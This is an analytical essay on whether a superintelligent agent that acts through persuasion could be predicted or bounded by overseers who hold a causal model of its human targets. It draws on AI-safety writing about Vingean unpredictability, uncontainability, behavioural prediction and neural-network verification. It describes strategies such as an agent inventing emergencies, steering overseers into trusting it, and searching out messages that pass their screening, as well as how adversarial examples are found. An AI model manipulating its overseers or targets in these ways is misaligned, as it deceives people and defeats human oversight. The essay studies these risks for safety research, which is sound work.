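# Can a superintelligent agent be predicted from a detailed causal model of its human targets?

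## What is being asked, and what a causal model of a person is

One question in AI safety is whether a causal model of people would make a superintelligent agent predictable. The agent is an AI system far more capable than any person, and it acts on the world partly or wholly by talking to people. If someone had a causal model of those people detailed enough to predict what each would do on receiving a given message, could they also predict what the agent would be able to get those people to do?

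An agent's *targets* are the people or groups whose beliefs or actions its outputs may change. Two kinds of safety measure depend on them. *Containment* limits an agent's effects by restricting its channels to the outside world, but a contained agent that answers questions still has a channel to whoever reads the answers. *Oversight* means that people, often with tools, judge the agent's outputs and correct or stop it. Under either measure, the people who guard against the agent are also among its targets.

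*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines *superintelligence* as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines it more strongly, as an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. The stronger definition suits that paper's aim of finding limits, because anything impossible for such an agent is also impossible for a less capable one. The weaker definition is enough for showing that a superintelligence *could* do something, and the easiest proof is that a human has already done it.

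### The dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in this second way. The institute is a nonprofit whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Between May and September 2026 he published a dialogue, written as a mock quiz show, from discarded 2024 drafts of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One contestant, Soberskeptic, mostly guesses that a feat is impossible, while the other, Oldhand, mostly guesses that it is possible. The host then reveals that clever humans, or in one case algae, have managed it. In one round the feat is reading a secret encryption key off a device's power light with a video camera. Security researchers had recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on speakers connected to the same USB hub as the phone. Oldhand does rule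 out travel faster than light.

The last round is about what a superintelligence could set in motion inside a human mind by talking. Soberskeptic imagines a contest of wills, in which a person can always refuse. Oldhand thinks this is the wrong level for the discussion. He pictures an agent that looks at a brain roughly as a security expert looks at a computer, as a system of parts, and searches for a path through those parts that ends where the agent wants. He also lists conditions that a secure mind would have to meet, and human minds come nowhere near meeting them. A secure mind would never accept a conclusion that did not follow from its premises, or enter a state that endangered itself or others. Its mistakes would be random and particular to each person, so no bad idea could spread from one person to the next. In Oldhand's view, refusal does not help much either, since an agent could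 steer a stubborn person towards a stubborn belief that suits it, such as the belief that talking to the agent is perfectly safe.

The hardware rounds are good evidence that a confident first guess of "impossible" is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about brains. An attacker can buy a second phone of the same model, open it up and repeat a failed attack as often as necessary. Even so, the attack on the power light needed the device to keep using its key for about an hour. Nobody can reset a person and try again. Soberskeptic makes the related point that some series of words might exist that would move a particular person, but a superintelligence might still be unable to work it out from that person's social media profile. Oldhand answers this only in general terms.

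Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail, as detailed weather forecasts do after about ten days. More intelligence does not remove this limit, because nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they consider the question of how it affects behaviour partly unsolved. They conclude only that if even a superintelligence cannot tell how a person will respond in some circumstances, it will find precise, long-term control of that person harder.

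A broader form of the same dispute continued in October 2026, when Scott Alexander replied to the psychologist Steven Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had objected that people who fear superintelligence treat it as omniscient, whereas any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that his argument requires only that AI will at some point be more intelligent than humans. That may be enough for his purpose, but it does not settle whether an AI could influence a particular person, because an agent could be more intelligent than every human and still know too little about one of them to predict her.

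### A causal model of one decision

A causal model describes what would happen under an intervention, as well as what tends to occur together. It consists of variables and their mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the values of its direct causes.

Take an invented case. Ana looks after a company's archive and decides whether to grant requests for access. The model has four variables: whether she knows the person asking (K), whether the message is warm or plain (M), how far she trusts the person (T), and whether she grants the request (Y). People who know her tend to write more warmly, so K affects M. Both K and M affect T, and T affects Y. Half of all requests come from acquaintances. Of the acquaintances 80% write warmly, and of the strangers 20%. Once the effect of trust has worked its way through to her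 decision, the chances that she grants a request are these:

| | Warm message | Plain message |
|---|---|---|
| From an acquaintance | 90% | 80% |
| From a stranger | 30% | 20% |

In the archive's correspondence, warm messages succeed 78% of the time and plain ones 32%. Most of this 46-point gap exists because four in five warm messages come from people Ana already knows and trusts. If an experimenter made every request warm without changing who was asking, Ana would grant 60% of them. If the experimenter made them all plain, she would grant 50%, so warmth itself raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

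The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y | m) is the probability of Y among the cases where one *observes* message m. P(Y | do(m)) is the probability of Y if someone *delivers* message m, whatever the usual reasons for sending it. In Ana's case the two come out as follows, where the sum runs over acquaintance and stranger:

P(Y | m) = Σ P(Y | m, k) × P(k | m)

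P(Y | do(m)) = Σ P(Y | m, k) × P(k)

The formulas differ only in the last term. An observed message is evidence about who wrote it, so the observer has to weight the two rows of the table by P(k | m). The experimenter has cut the link from K to M and left all the other mechanisms unchanged. A warm message then carries no information about the sender, so the experimenter weights the rows by the plain proportions P(k).

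An agent that wants access to the archive needs the second kind of probability for its own situation. If Ana does not know the agent, that probability is 30% (the bottom row), but a forecaster who had learned only from the correspondence would have predicted 78%. Anyone who fits a model of people to records of past persuasion risks the same error, because the people who sent the persuasive messages also differed in other ways from those who did not.

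A serious model of Ana would be far larger. M would range over every text she could receive, and a conversation is a sequence of such texts, each of which can depend on her last reply. Nobody has sent most of those texts, so the mechanisms would have to hold for messages on which there are no data. A powerful agent might well look for its best options among those messages.

### Behavioural, cognitive and neural detail

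A modeller can describe Ana in more or less detail. A *behavioural* model, such as the table of four percentages, links messages to actions and leaves out whatever lies between them. A *cognitive* model includes beliefs, aims, attention and attitudes such as the trust variable T. A *neural* model describes brain cells, or larger brain regions, and the signals between them.

The behavioural model is easy to build and can be quite accurate for messages like those in the record. But if Ana has never had a message from a stranger saying that the archive's owner is in hospital and the doctors need a file within the hour, the model gives no guidance on how she would respond. A cognitive model may predict her response, because it includes what she would believe and what she cares about. Cognitive models in turn miss inputs that affect a person without giving her a reason to act. For example, flashing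 lights can cause a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. A good enough neural model would reveal this vulnerability, which no inventory of the person's beliefs would.

The most detailed model does not necessarily predict best. Heninger and Johnson describe the difficulty for whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A modeller hopes to replace each real neuron with a much simpler one that has a few variables and still reproduces the behaviour that matters at the larger scale. If the neuron behaves chaotically, there may be no simple replacement that is good enough, and the modeller has to model its proteins. If the proteins also amplify small uncertainties, the next step may be a quantum-mechanical calculation of atoms. Each step requires more measurement of the living brain and more computing.

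Coarse facts, though, can remain stable even when fine ones can't be predicted. Heninger and Johnson note that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion can be predicted even when the particular motion can't, but that in more complicated kinds of chaos the statistics also shift unpredictably. Ana might grant 78% of warm requests year after year, even if nobody could trace her reasons through her neurons on any given morning.

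This narrows the opening dispute somewhat. Oldhand's superintelligence studies which brain areas do what kind of work on which concepts, a description well above the level of single cells. To refute Oldhand's position, someone who argues that exact neural prediction is impossible would also need to show that the uncertainty survives at this coarser level and affects the decisions the agent cares about.

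### Three tasks

"Predicting the agent" can refer to any of three tasks, and a model of the targets contributes differently to each.

| Task | Question | Needed besides a model of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the response | How likely is outcome Y if the agent delivers message m? | Nothing, provided that the model is right about m |
| Predicting the choice | Which message will the agent send? | The agent's aims, its own beliefs about the target, and how well it searches |
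| Bounding all messages | Does any available message make Y more likely than some threshold? | A way to cover every message, including those that nobody has thought of |

The last task is about the *reachable set*, which contains every outcome that at least one available message, or sequence of messages, would bring about with probability greater than a threshold p. Showing that an outcome Y is outside this set requires showing that P(Y | do(m)) is at most p for every message or sequence m that the agent could send.

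Suppose Ana's overseers have a perfect response model, which gives the probability that she grants access after reading any message they enter. They try a million messages, and none gives a probability above 60%. But a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^400 different hundred-word strings, and although nearly all of these are gibberish, there are still more sensible ones than the overseers could ever test. The agent may also search them far better than the overseers do. So even with a perfect model, the overseers can't put an upper limit on the probability for untried messages or predict which message the agent will send.

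Knowing the agent's choice would leave other gaps. Overseers who knew its next message word for word would still need the model of Ana to predict her response. They also wouldn't know about the messages the agent didn't choose, which it might send next week for a different purpose.

A bound would be more useful to them than either kind of forecast. If no message could raise the chance of a yes above 1%, it would hardly matter which one the agent picked. But if they failed to find a bound, they couldn't conclude that the agent would succeed. Soberskeptic's remark about the social media profile applies here, because a message that would work on Ana may exist even if the agent has no way to find it.

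If noise in the brain affects Ana's decision, nobody can say for certain whether she will grant a particular request. That limits how well her responses can be predicted, but it caps the agent's chances only if the noise affects the decision at stake whichever message she receives. Her exact words in saying yes could be quite unpredictable even if the yes itself was nearly certain.

### Who holds the model

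In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the agent has a detailed model of the human, who has only a feeling of confidence. When we ask whether overseers can predict the agent from such a model, we assume that they have one too, or that only they have one. How useful the model is depends on who has it.

If only the agent has the model, it can use the model to guide its search, while the overseers must judge each message by common sense. If only the overseers have the model, they can run every message through it before Ana reads the message, and hold back any that seem dangerous. The second case is the favourable one, but it may not last, because the agent can learn something about Ana from each of her replies. An agent that can learn by observation and experiment, as Pinker says all intelligent systems must, could use the conversation to build its own model.

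Even if the agent and the overseers have the same model, the overseers have the harder task, because they need to rule out every message that would work, while the agent needs only one. Their models will probably also differ slightly. Where the overseers' model is wrong and the agent's is right, some messages may pass the screening and affect Ana in ways the overseers did not expect.

The limits that Heninger and Johnson describe apply to anyone making predictions. Chaos that kept the agent from foreseeing Ana's decision would also keep her overseers from foreseeing it, so it would make their screening less reliable as well as making the agent less capable. It is also not obvious that overseers should want the most detailed model they can get. The agent would lack that model, and if overseers stored it on a system the agent could read, they would lose their advantage in the one case where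 they had it.

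## Predicting which message the agent would choose

Even with a perfect model of how Ana responds to messages, her overseers would still have to work out which message the agent will send. The agent is more capable than they are, and a well-known argument about chess suggests that this alone prevents them from predicting its choices.

### The chess argument

In 1997 the IBM program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could have predicted Deep Blue's move in every position could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so weaker players cannot predict all its moves. This inability to predict an agent's exact actions because it chooses better than the predictor can is called *Vingean unpredictability*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas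 about AI, quotes Vinge on his attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would steer towards a win. Yudkowsky gives a more everyday case in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive because he knows where the friend is trying to go and trusts the friend to find the way.

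A thought experiment on Arbital's page separates the two kinds of prediction. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably seen something you missed. Likewise, if a very capable agent sends an odd message, Ana's overseers should conclude that it has probably seen something they missed, not that the message will fail.

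The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this from chess to the world. It says that as AIs get smarter, their exact actions will be harder to predict, but the destination they reach will be easier to predict. This holds only if some route leads to the destination. Deep Blue would not have won with only its king left. In chess, a long record of games shows that a strong program can beat a weaker player from the usual starting position. But Ana's overseers are still trying to find out whether any message would get the agent into the archive, so they can't assume that it will succeed because it is intelligent.

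### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
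2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof shows at most that every person will mispredict some of the agent's decisions, because Step 3 works only for someone who can predict nearly everything the agent does. A person who predicted a tenth of its decisions, or all its moves in noughts and crosses, would not be as smart as the agent. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. Ana's overseers would mainly want to know whether they would mispredict the dangerous decisions, which the proof does not show.

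Step 3 also assumes that the ability to predict comes from the person's own intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up predicting its moves "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment below the page that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This would give the right move, though the reader admits it would take an unfeasible amount of time. It might be practical for a simpler agent, because overseers can hold a message back while they do the calculations.

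A copy of the agent would be a better aid. If the overseers run it on the same input, with the same random numbers, it will produce the same message, even if they don't understand why. Neither of the two computer science results that Yampolskiy cites rules this out. By Rice's theorem, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But the overseers only want to know what one program does with one input, and they can find out by running it. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility is that some complex programs can be predicted only by running them, which overseers with a copy can do.

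The model of Ana would make the copy more useful because it could supply her replies, so the overseers could simulate the whole conversation before the real Ana saw any of it. But anyone who reads the simulated messages becomes a target too.

A person can also match the agent by understanding the problem completely. Humans can play perfect noughts and crosses, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against them. This doesn't contradict step 4, because they equal the superintelligence at one game and remain far behind it in general. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the proof as established but not rigorous, with the note "definition of superhuman?" beside it. That seems fair. The proof is sound for an unaided person expected to predict everything, but it leaves most practical cases open.

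Chess programs provide a partial test. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, would rate each legal move in a position. The networks had to do this without search, although Stockfish itself searches through many possible continuations. The training data came from 10 million human games and included about 15 billion Stockfish ratings. The largest network, playing the moves it rated highest, reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training ratings. A much smaller network chose Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of test positions, but some of its misses were harmless because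 Stockfish may rate several moves equally.

These results fit the chess argument, because learning to predict Stockfish made the networks strong players, and their imperfect predictions went with weaker play than Stockfish's. They also show that a predictor can work quite differently from the agent and still predict it fairly well. But the networks learned from billions of Stockfish's own ratings. People would have to run a superintelligence a great many times to collect similar data.

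Playing well is not enough to predict weaker players well, either. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) compared the moves of strong chess engines with those that humans had played. Strong versions of the engine Leela matched more human moves than its early, nearly random versions did, but the best matched only 46%. No version matched players of one level much better than players of another. One strong version matched 40% of the moves at each of three player ratings, 1100, 1500 and 1900. Choosing well and predicting someone else's choice are partly separate skills, so judging either skill by the other can lead to overestimates or underestimates.

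### A choice between three messages

In the simplest case, the model of Ana is enough to predict which message the agent would choose. Suppose the agent is a stranger to her and can send one of three messages: a plain request, a warm one, or the emergency message about the archive's owner in hospital. The first two numbers in the middle column come from the table for strangers above, and the rest are invented.

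| Message | Ana grants access | Ana alerts security |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 1% |
| Warm request | 30% | 2% |
| Emergency | 55% | 40% |

If the agent cares only about getting access, knows these probabilities and makes no mistakes, it will send the message m with the highest P(Y | do(m)), where Y is the outcome that Ana grants access. That is the emergency message. Overseers can predict this choice by comparing three numbers, even if the agent is superintelligent. As in noughts and crosses, they can see the complete problem, so greater intelligence would not change the answer.

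Now suppose they don't know the agent's goal. If it wants above all to avoid an alert, it will send the plain request. If it values access at +1 and an alert at −1, the expected values are 0.19 for the plain request, 0.28 for the warm one and 0.15 for the emergency one, so it will send the warm one. Each of the three messages is the best choice for some reasonable goal, and the model of Ana is the same in every case.

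The overseers might try to infer the goal from the agent's past behaviour. But the agent may send the warm message because it is weighing access against the risk of an alert, or because it cares only about access and wrongly believes that the emergency message would work 25% of the time. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the world to an observer who knows its goal, but behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

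There may be other ways to learn the goal. In a 1998 reply to Vinge, quoted by Yampolskiy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that since humans will create the first superintelligences, we should be able to influence their values and so predict roughly what they will do with the world. That depends on developers succeeding in giving an AI the values they intend. Overseers might also predict some intermediate steps without knowing the goal, because those steps are useful for almost any goal. If we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, to use Arbital's example, we could guess that they carry power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, overseers might expect agents with many different goals to try to win Ana's trust. That narrows down the kind of message somewhat, but not what the agent would do with her trust.

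The overseers' calculation is right for the three messages, but it predicts the agent's behaviour only if the agent has no other options. The agent could also send the warm request first and the emergency a week later, or write to Ana's manager. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the problem with noughts and crosses. A program that can only mark squares will never beat a competent human, but one that can use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent might.

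Finally, suppose the agent can send any text, but only text. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible messages of 100 tokens. The rule of taking the maximum still defines a best message, but as with the hundred-word strings earlier, nobody can find it by checking every one.

The agent can't go through the list either. It will send the best message it finds, which depends on where it looks and how long it searches. To predict the exact message, overseers would need to know its search method as well as its goal. A huge number of rewordings would probably also work about equally well, so a small difference in the search could change every sentence.

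That may not matter much, because overseers could still predict the kind of message. If every successful message they find describes a made-up emergency, they might reasonably expect the agent to make one up too. Yampolskiy cites a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld that supports the general idea. They found that some physical processes whose details can't be predicted without simulating every step become predictable at a coarser level of description. But the overseers' guess would be based on the messages they had found. A better search might turn up a kind they had never considered, and if it worked better, a capable agent would use it.

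### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when an observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent than the observer, but Arbital notes that an agent less competent than a human overall could also be uncontainable if it searched options that humans find hard to explore.

It tends to arise in *rich domains*. A domain is rich for us if it is too large and irregular for us to search fully and if we cannot easily use its known rules to rule out outcomes. Conversation with a human seems to meet both conditions, while noughts and crosses on paper meets neither.

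Under *strong uncontainability*, the agent's strategies also use facts that the observer doesn't know. A tenth-century observer would understand the problem of cooling a house, and might suggest diverting a stream through it. But he wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so he wouldn't think of an air conditioner himself or recognise it as a solution if someone showed him the plans.

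Yampolskiy reproduces Arbital's arguments for thinking that a superintelligence is strongly uncontainable when it deals with people: human psychology is very complicated, it has many unknown pathways, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. But a domain may be understood well enough to rule out surprises. For example, we know the rules of chemistry and how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals.

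A complete model of human psychology would supply part of this understanding. If the tenth-century observer had a perfect simulator of physical objects, he could enter the plans and watch the simulated room get colder without learning anything about gases. Overseers with a complete model of Ana could likewise enter any message and see what she would do, even if the message worked through a psychological mechanism that no one had discovered. The model would therefore remove the strong form of uncontainability for effects on Ana herself.

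It would not remove the ordinary form. The simulator would have helped the tenth-century observer judge plans for an air conditioner, but not come up with them. Our knowledge of chemistry is more useful in this respect. Chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged, so we know that no combination of chemicals can turn one element into another without testing them all. A model of Ana that gives the right answer for each message might not contain any such rule about all messages, and without one her mind would remain a rich domain for her overseers.

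The model also covers only Ana. Suppose it predicts that, after reading a message, she will almost certainly install a small program on the archive's server. Whether that is harmful depends on the program, which a model of human psychology does not describe. A message might also lead her to build a device whose operation depends on facts only the agent knows. The overseers would predict her actions correctly but misjudge the consequences. An agent that could act through her in this way would still be strongly uncontainable.

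They would also have to be sure that the model was complete. The tenth-century observer might have thought he knew everything relevant to keeping a house cool. Years of correct predictions about ordinary messages would not show that the model would predict the effects of unusual ones correctly.

### What past behaviour reveals

If the overseers can't work out the agent's choice by reasoning, they might watch the agent for a while and extrapolate from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far such extrapolation can go when something in the environment changes. In their setting, an AI has an internal causal model of the world and makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Observers know what the AI is trying to maximise, and they have seen its decisions and the results in the original environment.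 They also assume that the AI is *grounded* there, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each decision would lead to in that environment.

An AI is *weakly predictable* after the change if the observers can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision, they must show that it would be worse than some alternative under every internal model the AI could have that is consistent with what they have seen. The AI is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all decisions except one.

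The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It now has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Observers can't rule out either treatment, even though the data seem to favor A. Among the patients so far, 40% already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and for them A always worked and B worked half the time. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does at that blood pressure. In one internal model that fits all the data, A would work for 80% of patients on the drug and B for 20%. In another that fits equally well, B would work for 80% and A for 40%. The AI would choose A if it had the first model and B if it had the second, and the observers can't tell which it has.

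The general condition comes from considering the worst case. Let z be the blood pressure that the drug produces. To rule out B, the observers have to suppose that A would fail, and B would work, for everyone who did not have z before. If A still comes out ahead, the AI will not choose B. For two treatments that either work or fail, this happens exactly when

P_A(z and A works) + P_B(z and B fails) > 1

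where P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the observers have seen under each treatment. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too low. If 90% of patients had already had blood pressure z, with the same success rates, it would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observers could rule out B. So they can predict the AI when the new conditions were already common in the old environment, and often can't when those conditions were rare.

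Bellot and colleagues also vary the assumptions. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments gives tighter limits on what it might do in a new one. If the AI learns only that certain mechanisms have changed, and neither it nor the observers know how, then its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. The observers' predictions are also worse if the AI is pursuing a substitute for the goal they have measured. They can still draw some conclusions if they know how closely the two goals are related, but without any such knowledge they can't rule out anything.

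The observers in this theorem fail because the AI could hold different beliefs that all fit their data. Vingean unpredictability plays no part, since the theorem would apply just as well to an AI much less intelligent than they are. More varied tests can help. Richens and Everitt's theorem, which Levine describes, shows that if an agent with a known goal does nearly as well as possible under a large family of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to that goal. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the variables its success depends on, whereas a persuasive message works by altering the person who reads it. The agent must also be competent across the whole family of changes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where it is not, observers can construct a model that explains its behaviour but is wrong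 about how the world works.

A causal model of the targets could fill some of the gap that Bellot and colleagues describe. Suppose the overseers have watched the agent write only to people who knew that it was an AI, and now it will write to people who don't. Its earlier messages may reveal little of what it believes about the new group. But if the overseers have an accurate model of that group, and can assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate too, they know what it expects from each message. With a known goal and a short list of messages, they could then predict its choice as they did with Ana. A very capable agent is more likely to have accurate beliefs than a less capable one, so in this respect greater intelligence makes an agent easier to predict. If its beliefs might be wrong, the overseers would also need to know what it believes about these people, which a model of the people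 doesn't contain.

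## Bounding what any message could do

Overseers who can't predict which message the agent will choose might instead try to show that the choice doesn't matter. To do that, they need a limit on how much any message the agent could send would affect Ana.

### The reachable set

Let M be the set of messages the agent can send, and p the highest probability of harm that the overseers will accept. The reachable set is then

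R(p) = {Y : P(Y | do(m)) > p for at least one m in M}

In a conversation, m stands for a complete strategy, which specifies what the agent writes next after each reply Ana might give.

A causal model gives P(Y | do(m)) for one message at a time. One successful message shows that Y is in the set, but failed messages show that Y is outside it only if they include every message in M. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against the same error in research on neural networks, where researchers often argue that a network must be robust because an attack on it failed.

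Random testing supports a weaker claim. If the overseers drew a million messages at random and none worked, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million messages drawn the same way would work. But the agent doesn't choose its messages at random, and if M is very large, three in a million messages is still a huge number.

To get a real bound, the overseers have to use the structure of the model. In the small model of Ana, a message affects her decision only through her trust T. So, summing over levels of trust t,

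P(Y | do(m)) = Σ P(Y | t) × P(t | do(m)) ≤ the largest value of P(Y | t)

The chance that Ana grants a request is an average of her grant rates at different levels of trust, so no message can raise it above the highest of those rates by changing her trust. If she granted at most 1% of requests even from people she trusted completely, the overseers would know, without reading any messages, that none could succeed more than 1% of the time. For Ana as described, this bound is useless because she grants 90% of warm requests from acquaintances. The bound would also fail if a message could affect her decision in a way the model leaves out, such as through fear.

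### Neural networks as a test case

Such bounds are hard to find even when the causal model is complete, as it is for an artificial neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values in the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. This function is often the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers can read every weight, set any neuron to any value, and run the same input as often as they like, which is far more access than anyone has to a person.

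Even so, networks can have weaknesses that their designers don't expect. An *adversarial example* is a picture that an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, labelled correctly until someone changed it slightly. A common way to find one is to use the network's weights to calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would favour a wrong label. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little in that direction and repeats the process. Each change can be too small for a person to notice, but thousands of them together can change the label.

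In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that no adversarial example exists near a given input. They call a network *locally robust* at an input x if changing each of x's values by at most δ never changes the label the network gives. Local robustness covers every input in a region, so it has the same form as the bound Ana's overseers want.

A small invented network shows how a program can prove such a claim without trying each input. The network takes one number x between −1 and 1, has two neurons with values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because the two neurons are never both at 1. So the program splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is at 0 and the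 output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is at 0 and the output is at most 1. The two cases cover every x, which proves the claim.

Each neuron that the program has to split on can double the number of cases, so n ReLUs may produce 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Better methods avoid most of the splits, but Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed input that breaks the claim is easy to check, but every known method for finding one, or showing that none exists, becomes impractically slow on the hardest large cases. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

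Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can encode logic puzzles. Take a puzzle with variables that are true (1) or false (0), and a list of conditions such as "at least one of a, b and c is true". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one neuron can check one condition. With some extra neurons to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, a network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every such network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and solving these puzzles is a standard NP-complete problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 test problems built this way, half of them with solutions and half without.

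NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out faults between the tested cases. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs. For one network it found an input that broke a desired property, and for another it ran out of time.

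### What verifiers can handle

Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The size of a network is usually given as its number of parameters, which are mostly weights. The problems included these:

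| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to one given picture, from a single pixel to every pixel |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes to one given picture of at most 1/255 of the brightness range |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one given sentence |
| Networks for certifying that a control system is safe | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits |

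The properties of the large networks are local. Only the last row has properties that cover the whole range of situations the system might face, and the networks in that row have between two and six inputs. The transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models, but they were deliberately kept small, with two or three layers, because transformers are hard to verify.

The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to Ana reading a message. One was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses 30 numbers to choose a label. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. Such a proof doesn't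 show that the classifier will recognise every way of asking the question, because it doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

The best program can also still fail on moderately large image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen ran it on six networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove, with 10,000 pictures for each. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (about 5%), and on 14% of the problems for the hardest network.

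These limits may change quickly. Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. But a bound for Ana would have to cover every message, and so far verifiers have proved properties that broad only for very small networks.

### How far the analogy with brains goes

The networks show that a complete causal model doesn't automatically provide a bound, and the same should be true of a perfect model of Ana. Her brain has tens of billions of neurons, each more complicated than a ReLU, so a bound on its behaviour would probably be harder to prove unless someone found a simplifying rule like the one about trust.

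The analogy is much weaker evidence that a few odd words could make a person do something drastic. Attackers find adversarial examples by using a network's weights or by running it many times, and nobody can do either with Ana's brain. Someone with a perfect model of her could search that instead. Experiments on classifiers can't establish whether the search would find anything, because that depends on facts about people.

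People also differ from the classifiers in these tests, which take one picture and return one label. Ana reads a message over time, remembers earlier ones, and can stop reading or ask a colleague. She may notice that something is wrong and refuse to continue, but because she remembers earlier messages, an agent can also build up a false impression over several weeks.

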